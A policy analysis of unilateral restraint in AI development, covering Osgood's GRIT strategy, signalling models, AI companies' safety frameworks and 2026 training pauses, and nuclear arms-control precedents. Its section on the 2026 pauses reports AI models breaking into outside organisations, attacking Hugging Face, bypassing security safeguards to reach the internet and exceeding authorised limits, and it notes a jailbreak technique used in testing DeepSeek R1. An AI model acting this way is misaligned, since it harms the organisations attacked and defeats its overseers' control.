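Patell and Guest study restraint in using powerful AI and leave aside promises not to build it, but both problems they identify also apply to limits on development. The gain from breaking a training limit grows as the technology approaches a decisive advantage, and a new president may want to abandon the limit. Spending money up front also proves little about a government's intentions, because one that planned to race in secret would pay even more than an honest one to make its rival pause.

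But a promise not to build leaves more time to punish a violation. By the time a country can break a promise not to use a decisive advantage, it already has the advantage and nobody can punish it. A country that breaks a training limit may still be months away from a decisive advantage. A rival that notices in time can resume its own training or cut off trade, so the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in repeated games still has some force. However, a country that promises not to build gives up the whole capability, including its medical and commercial uses, even though its rival may fear only a few military uses.

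### Osgood's small steps

All this assumes that a government knows what it wants to promise. Two hostile governments may find that hard to decide, since each can wait for the other to make the first concession. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

Suppose Washington followed his strategy by opening one AI data centre to foreign inspectors. It would first announce the visit publicly as part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension, and invite Beijing to respond in its own way. Then it would carry out the visit as announced, so that Beijing could see that it had kept its word. If Beijing did nothing, Washington would still keep the data centre open for a considerable time, even during a dispute over something else. If Beijing took a comparable step, Washington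 would take a larger one. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security. Washington would therefore keep its means of defence throughout, and could eventually close the data centre if Beijing never responded.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes several of Osgood's other rules. The steps should come from different fields, including science, economics and law, and the opponent should not be able to predict the next one. They must also be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice insincerity. President John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is a well-known example of the approach, though it is unclear whether he had GRIT in mind. The Belfer Center article reports that he knew Osgood's book, while the magazine reports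 that his national security adviser did not hear of the strategy until many years later.

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They differ mainly in what happens when the other side doesn't reciprocate. A government playing tit-for-tat would close the data centre as soon as Beijing failed to reciprocate. If both sides played that way, a single mistaken report of cheating could start a long series of retaliations. GRIT would give Beijing time to debate its response and Washington time to correct a mistake. A hostile rival could also benefit during that time without giving anything back, so the early steps have to be small.

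### How small can the first step be?

A step can also be too small to convince anyone. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, base an experiment on a version of his model. Benign players have stag hunt preferences and would rather cooperate with a partner than exploit one, while hostile players have prisoner's dilemma preferences and would rather exploit. Players know their own type but not their partner's, and each pair plays two rounds, so both players can learn about their partner from the first round before the second.

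The model's payoffs determine how much the first round should matter compared with the second. A hostile player who pretends to be benign always does worse in the first round, but may get to exploit a trusting partner in the second. Cooperation is therefore evidence that a player is benign only if the first round matters enough to deter hostile players from pretending. But if it matters too much, benign players won't risk cooperating either. The table gives the range in which only benign players cooperate in the first round, with the stakes of the second round set at 1.

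| Chance that the partner is benign | Smallest convincing first step | Largest first step a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Greater distrust therefore calls for a smaller first step, as Osgood would expect, but it also leaves much less room for error. The power-shift problem makes this worse. If AI progress raised the later stakes tenfold, a first step worth 1 today would effectively be worth 0.1. That is too little to convince anyone at these levels of trust, because a hostile government would willingly accept a modest limit now and wait for a larger gain later. Yoder and Haynes point to later models in which reassurance remains possible even as power shifts, though under more difficult conditions.

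They tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. Benign players accounted for less than 60 percent of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But they cooperated much less overall than the model predicts. When each had a one-in-three chance of facing another benign player, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that genuine security-seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. If officials behave at all like these students, a well-chosen first step would help but might well fail between two governments that deeply distrust each other.

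This is a problem for GRIT, because the features that make a step safe also make it easier for a hostile government to imitate. Osgood's insistence that steps continue for a considerable time helps a little. A government gives up almost nothing by opening a data centre for one afternoon, but it gives up many opportunities to use the site secretly if it keeps it open for two years.

### Which AI signals would a rival believe?

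Publishing safety research is probably the easiest signal to send. It takes researchers' time and perhaps gives up a small commercial advantage. Anyone can read the papers, but outsiders can't tell what the company has kept back. A government or company can stop publishing at any time but cannot take back what it has published, which matters if a technique for controlling AI also makes it more capable. Publishing is a safe, public first step under GRIT and easy to continue, but it is weak evidence of restraint. Patell and Guest note that developers already want models that behave as intended, so spending money on this work is little evidence of their intentions unless they also promise restraint in public. A company racing as fast as it could might publish the same papers. The research could still make pacing easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

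Inviting inspectors is more convincing because it is riskier for a cheater than for an honest government. Both risk revealing trade secrets and how far ahead they are, but the cheater also risks exposing a forbidden training run. The inspectors would have to visit companies as well as government sites. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating private companies' capabilities as an extension of American power. Regular visits would also help with the type-shift problem, since they would give the rival new evidence after each change of government.

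How much the rival could observe would depend on who the inspectors were and where they could go. Beijing would trust Chinese inspectors most, but they would also alarm Washington most. Washington would accept a neutral third party more easily. Beijing might reasonably dismiss a report by an American auditor, even one who worked inside the company. None of these inspectors could rule out a secret site. Washington could end the visits at any time, but Beijing would notice and could treat that as a warning. Washington couldn't take back what the inspectors had already learned, though it could limit the damage by starting with a single site.

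A legal limit on training could require the greatest sacrifice of the three, depending on where the government set it. A ceiling ten times higher than the largest planned training run would prove nothing, because no company would have to change its plans. A ceiling low enough to stop all progress might be a larger risk than a distrustful government would accept as a first step. At some level between these, companies would have to give up training runs they wanted, and a rival could begin to distinguish a restrained government from one that was only pretending.

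Beijing could read an American law but could not tell from the text whether companies were obeying it, so the law would need inspections as well. Beijing would also look for exemptions, particularly for secret military programmes. Congress could repeal the law only by a public vote, which would give Beijing some warning, but a president could weaken it more quietly by declining to enforce it. Congress could also write the limit to expire after a year unless China adopted a similar one. That would fit GRIT and reduce the harm if Washington had misjudged Beijing, but companies could put off their largest training runs for a year, so the law would be weaker evidence of restraint.

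A Chinese law would probably reassure Washington less, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts that would have to hold the government to it. Quek cites research suggesting that authoritarian leaders also face audience costs, so a public promise by Xi would still have some credibility. American officials would struggle to judge how much, so they would have more reason to insist on inspections.

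## Have AI companies kept limits that their rivals did not match?

AI companies have published promises of restraint since 2023, and several of these promises have come under competitive pressure. Most leading American developers have a safety framework, a voluntary document listing dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. For more than two years, Anthropic's framework came closest to unilateral restraint.

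### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the last. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its precautions, according to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

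Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before it cited competition as a reason. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed warning signs for level 4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had made the 2023 version outdated. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that in May 2025 the company also stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the risk.

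Even so, Anthropic applied the level 3 protections after its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The protections include software that blocks dangerous requests. The company still promises not to weaken them, whatever its rivals do.

The main change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take by itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. An appendix explains when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined roughly as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

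| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safeguards | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | To delay until it has contained the risk or lost its lead |
| Not clearly ahead | Strong at every close competitor | To delay until its own are at least as strong |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak at one or more close competitors | Nothing about delay |

The top row is a unilateral promise that lasts only as long as the lead, and the middle row is a conditional commitment. The bottom row describes a close race with a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in most race models. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so Anthropic has largely promised to do what a self-interested leader would do anyway. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider"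 doing so, but neither is a promise.

### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

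Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had always said the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that if the policy had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them made future coordination harder among AI companies and with governments.

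Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the new policy some support, because in the model a follower's pause does not reduce the danger, and Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer. A public pledge is credible if breaking it would hurt the company, and Anthropic seems to have suffered very little. Nine months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A rival company, or a government in Beijing, could reasonably conclude that investors will not punish an AI company for withdrawing a safety promise.

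### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

A year earlier, both companies had allowed exceptions to their own limits based on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

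Google DeepMind's exception is broader. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that the company's own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave no test for deciding when the others had done too little.

OpenAI's exception is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it depends on a rival's release and requires a public announcement. Anthropic's depends on a lead that the company estimates itself, partly from private information. But OpenAI's exception could apply often, because a single Chinese release might be enough to trigger it, even if every American developer had kept its safeguards. Users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so staying "more protective" than that model's developer would be a very low standard.

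### Who paused in 2026, and for how long?

American companies did hold back several times in 2026, mostly after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Restraint | Trigger | Length | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its training (August) | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Anthropic also held back, after its own incidents |
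| Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (August) | Its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks | OpenAI had already paused |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models (September) | A model gained unauthorised internet access | Unclear | No known match |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Past the planned October release | No known match |
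| Anthropic delayed new models (November) | No incident | At least six weeks for its next training run | No known match |

The two companies that paused training in August probably did not coordinate, though it looks as if they did. Each was repairing its own systems, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Center for American Progress noted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that both companies largely restarted training once they had strengthened their safeguards.

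OpenAI's September pause is a better test, because its competitor Anthropic continued to release new models that autumn. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal OpenAI model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI later said that it had paused at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly put a figure on that cost, and it had a reason to emphasise it because it was also asking for standards that would bind its rivals.

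When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it postponed revenue from a finished product, so the decision is easier to observe than a pause in training. But the decision was also partly ordinary quality control, because customers might have blamed OpenAI if the model had exceeded its permissions on their computers.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, giving it six more weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He said no incident or known risk had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*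 adds that Anthropic postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

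Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest case of unilateral restraint among the American companies, because Anthropic was not responding to an accident and had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. The restraint is limited, because six weeks is less than a quarter of the American lead over China even if that lead is only six months, and Anthropic can continue other research in the meantime. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

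It is unclear how much of this follows from the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing. But Amodei presented the later delay as a voluntary precaution rather than a requirement of the policy.

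### From an employees' letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, but did not say how. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also supported coordinating to slow down as needed. These endorsements are conditional commitments at most, because neither company said how much it would slow down or what its rivals would have to do first.

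Amodei was more specific in "We Must Pace the Frontier", his essay of 12 September. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depended on other companies and governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

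Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one AI company reciprocating another's restraint, but the step both companies accepted doesn't slow development. It is useful because it makes a secret acceleration easier to notice, which helps joint pacing last in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead follows the same logic as Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead. Both allow more restraint when the lead is larger and almost none when there is a tie. But the national lead and the company's lead are very different in size. A six-month American lead over China does not allow Anthropic to pause for six months if OpenAI is only weeks behind. Without the second step, domestic competition would prevent any one company from using the time the national lead provides.

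### Two proposals for binding everyone

On the same day as Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They asked other leading developers to promise the same.

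OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores, although they are commercially sensitive.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes several gaps in OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify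 them. Publishing the scores before anyone has agreed to a limit could intensify a close race.

Amodei wants a law that would let government agencies, or testers they license, block the training or release of a model. Such a law would not bind Chinese companies.

### Would the White House accord slow anyone down?

On 29 September, six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) accepted the same obligations by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to appoint an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

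Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to decide how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable. His model has three equal companies. Each gains from arriving first but counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

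Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's values this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would require a reduction of only 0.0025, because someone wins the prize however slowly they all go.

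Gan starts from the same baseline as in his earlier model, an 18-month race with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule, which binds all three companies, lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If one company almost stops capability research by itself, its rivals still devote 35 percent of their computing power to that research, down from 50 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it bound all three.

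The accord's audits could still make companies more careful. Gan models this by raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, the same share would lower it to 4.1 percent.

This probably exaggerates how much of the benefit companies would undo, because the companies in the example spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and the other 75 percent on capability research, leaving nothing for customers. They can do this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs, but a company with shareholders could not. He also chose κ so that the companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, which makes the strength of the contest partly an assumption. His narrower point, that an audit does not remove the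 reward for being first, doesn't depend on those numbers.

A direct agreement on speed might also create legal problems, because agreements between rivals to limit what they produce can violate competition law. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. These legal risks may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism.

### What have Chinese companies promised?

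Chinese companies have signed similar promises. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. As written, the commitments were as strict as Anthropic's original pledge, and they made no exception for cases where rivals did not show the same restraint.

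The signatories were also supposed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then, none of the three Chinese signatories had published one comparable to those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though some Western signatories missed the deadline too.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. More of China's important developers signed these commitments than the Seoul ones. Like the White House accord, however, the commitments ask companies to manage risk without limiting how fast they develop AI, and set no threshold at which a company would stop.

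The closest Chinese equivalent to the old Anthropic policy comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger precautions, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is under control. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Chinese companies could adopt the framework, but it does not bind them.

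Evidence that companies keep these promises is mixed and mostly old. DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but the difference is very large and suggests that DeepSeek tested its model without making it hard to misuse.

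No Chinese company is known to have matched the American training pauses. Zhipu has postponed models, but because it lacked chips. Chinese companies have also had less reason to pause so far, since the attacks that led to the August and September pauses came from American models. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably sees a rushed American model as a greater danger than anything Chinese companies are building.

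Just before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that those rules were just as effective on its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked for third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this demand. Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese downloadable models from the framework it uses to review new American ones. The audits promised in the White House accord go a little further, but Beijing cannot learn much from them if the results stay secret.

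When a Chinese company releases a model openly, it gives up the option to withdraw it later, which OpenAI used with GPT-6.1 Astra. But in Gan's model, companies that published every finding immediately would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Chinese companies, however, publish finished models and keep some of their research private, so they still have a reason to race.

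### Which limits survived competition?

AI companies have kept precautions on released models longer than other limits. Anthropic has kept its protections against biological weapons since May 2025, and in October 2026 it completed a project to find weaknesses in them almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). These measures cost money and annoy some users, but they also protect the company from blame and allow it to keep training better models.

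Companies also kept to short pauses, although most are weak evidence of restraint. A company that cared only about winning would also stop to repair agents that were attacking other businesses, particularly with state attorneys general investigating. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence because such a company would have had less reason to accept it.

Anthropic made an open-ended promise to stop until a model is safe, whatever its rivals did, but dropped it before competition had forced the company to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind. The Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul made a similar promise, but none of them has published the thresholds that would show when it applies.

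## Which unilateral steps in arms control were reciprocated?

Nuclear powers have several times stopped a military activity or given up a weapon before a rival agreed to do the same. The rival sometimes followed within days and sometimes ignored the offer, and once it signed a treaty while secretly doing the opposite. Five of the six cases below were between Washington and Moscow, and the sixth also involved Beijing.

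### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. The commitment was conditional, because the Soviet Union reserved the right to resume if they didn't. Drawing on American government records, McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, notes that the timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a series of tests when the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about the timing, but the idea of a pause interested him. He went ahead with the American series and had extra tests added to it, in case he announced a pause afterwards.

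Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how a pause in testing would affect the military balance. American warheads delivered more explosive power for their weight than Soviet ones, and the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to narrow the gap if both sides kept testing. But a halt would also end some American programmes. The deputy defence secretary said a halt would be a military disadvantage, while Eisenhower's science adviser thought it would favour the United States, which was ahead. The political argument for a pause was clearer. The State Department wanted to correct the impression abroad that America was militaristic, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, lists world opinion and pressure from allies among the concerns that shaped the American position.

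Eisenhower agreed in August to stop testing from 31 October, and both countries then tested as much as they could before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first three days of November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook.

The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Negotiators tried to turn it into a permanent ban, but results from the last American tests made this much harder. Scientists had believed that seismographs could identify underground explosions of about 5 kilotons. By January 1959, they put the threshold nearer 20 kilotons, larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Washington therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, but by 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three a year.

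American officials grew more suspicious although they had little evidence of cheating. In April 1961, the intelligence agencies judged that Moscow had probably not tested, because getting caught would have done too much political damage. A month later, a White House official still argued that the risk of secret Soviet tests would grow for as long as the United States held back. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy also faced pressure at home to end the moratorium. Two days after Kennedy won the 1960 election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the warheads, called in a speech for an early return to underground testing.

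Kennedy gave up on a permanent ban after meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin. McDonnell quotes Kennedy telling congressional leaders that the question was now how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". On 8 August, the White House asked the commission for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of official documents. Khrushchev announced on 30 August that the Soviet Union would test again, and it did so two days later, before the United States did. In October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

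Nobody can assemble a series of nuclear tests in two days, so the Soviet Union must have prepared while the moratorium was in force. The two sides had agreed only to refrain from nuclear explosions, so preparing for them broke no promise. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, but historians cited by McDonnell found that its hurried tests had few instruments and produced little useful data. The Soviet Union had prepared better and therefore gained more from the moratorium's collapse. In October, Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another moratorium without controls, according to the State Department's *October 1961*.

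### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

Kennedy announced a narrower halt in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise took effect at once, before Moscow had replied. The Council on Foreign Relations says Kennedy and his speechwriter hid the speech's contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case either tried to stop the announcement.

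The United States gave up little by halting its atmospheric tests, because it had finished a large series of them the year before and could continue testing underground. The Soviet Union could easily verify the halt, since an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from thousands of kilometres away. Within seven weeks, American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which is still in force and prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China and France never signed it, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

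The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and saw them as a trial of the kind of strategy Osgood had proposed in GRIT. By his account, Moscow published the speech in full, stopped jamming most Western broadcasts and announced that it would stop producing strategic bombers. It also dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and Washington dropped its own objection to Hungary's delegation at the UN. The test ban followed, then a sale of American wheat and an understanding not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Few of these steps involved much sacrifice (missiles were already replacing bombers, for example). Etzioni still thought they had value, because the early steps were meant to change how each side saw the other. He wrote that the process slowed in the autumn, when West Germany objected, an election year approached and the public began to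 hope for more than the administration wanted.

The Belfer Center similarly credits the halt with leading quickly to the treaty. But Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy spoke, and a Time report from that month, *Foreign Relations*, lists the Moscow talks among the speech's announcements. The speech could have made agreement easier, but it did not cause his decision to negotiate. The two leaders had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Etzioni's sequence of events is convincing, but it cannot show what would have happened without the speech.

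A different objection is that the treaty prohibited only what was easy to give up. McDonnell notes that Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959 and that Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world". Four years later Khrushchev accepted the part of a test ban that needed no inspectors. Both countries went on to conduct more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and some critics concluded that it had made testing respectable. According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, the main American aims were originally to reduce the danger from fallout and to limit Soviet nuclear advances. The treaty largely achieved the first aim but did little to limit Soviet advances.

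The treaty also survived because neither government insisted on perfect compliance. Underground explosions sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, and any of these releases could have counted as a violation and given a government an excuse to leave. The National Security Archive (2013) found that an informal understanding spared both superpowers public criticism over the releases.

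### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action, so it is the clearest case of unilateral restraint among the six.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, suggests that Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is most plausibly explained by American planners' fear that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. It disputes the common explanation that the weapons were useless, because secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gained little by keeping biological ones and had a good reason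 to discourage other countries from acquiring them. The same step would have been a greater military sacrifice for some other countries.

The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate in 1972 by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation they created in the early 1970s. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

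Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Some Soviet officials may have found this belief convenient because it justified their own budgets. The American renunciation was honest, and Washington had destroyed its weapons in public, but Moscow could not easily confirm that the work had stopped, because a laboratory that studies anthrax to make vaccines looks much like one that studies it to make weapons.

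Even so, the United States did not restart its biological weapons programme after the Soviet deception was discovered. Nixon's decision to end the programme has lasted more than half a century because its value to the United States never depended on Soviet compliance.

### The moratorium Washington did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost 19 months.

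The Reagan administration argued it needed tests to keep its warheads reliable and develop new ones. It had invested heavily in missile defence research, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Officials also suspected Gorbachev had timed his offer to follow a busy period of Soviet testing, as Khrushchev had timed his in 1958, and they doubted they could verify a ban.

The objection that the Soviet Union could cheat on a test ban became weaker in July 1986, when American scientists set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington still refused to stop testing, so cheating was not its only concern. It also wanted to continue its own tests, whether or not Soviet compliance could be verified.

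Despite the refusal, Reagan was open to other arms control, and in December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev had more success with another one-year moratorium, which he declared in October 1991. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which later presidents extended for decades. By the time Congress acted, the Soviet Union no longer existed and demand for new American warheads had fallen sharply.

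### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. American bombers would no longer stand ready to take off with nuclear weapons.

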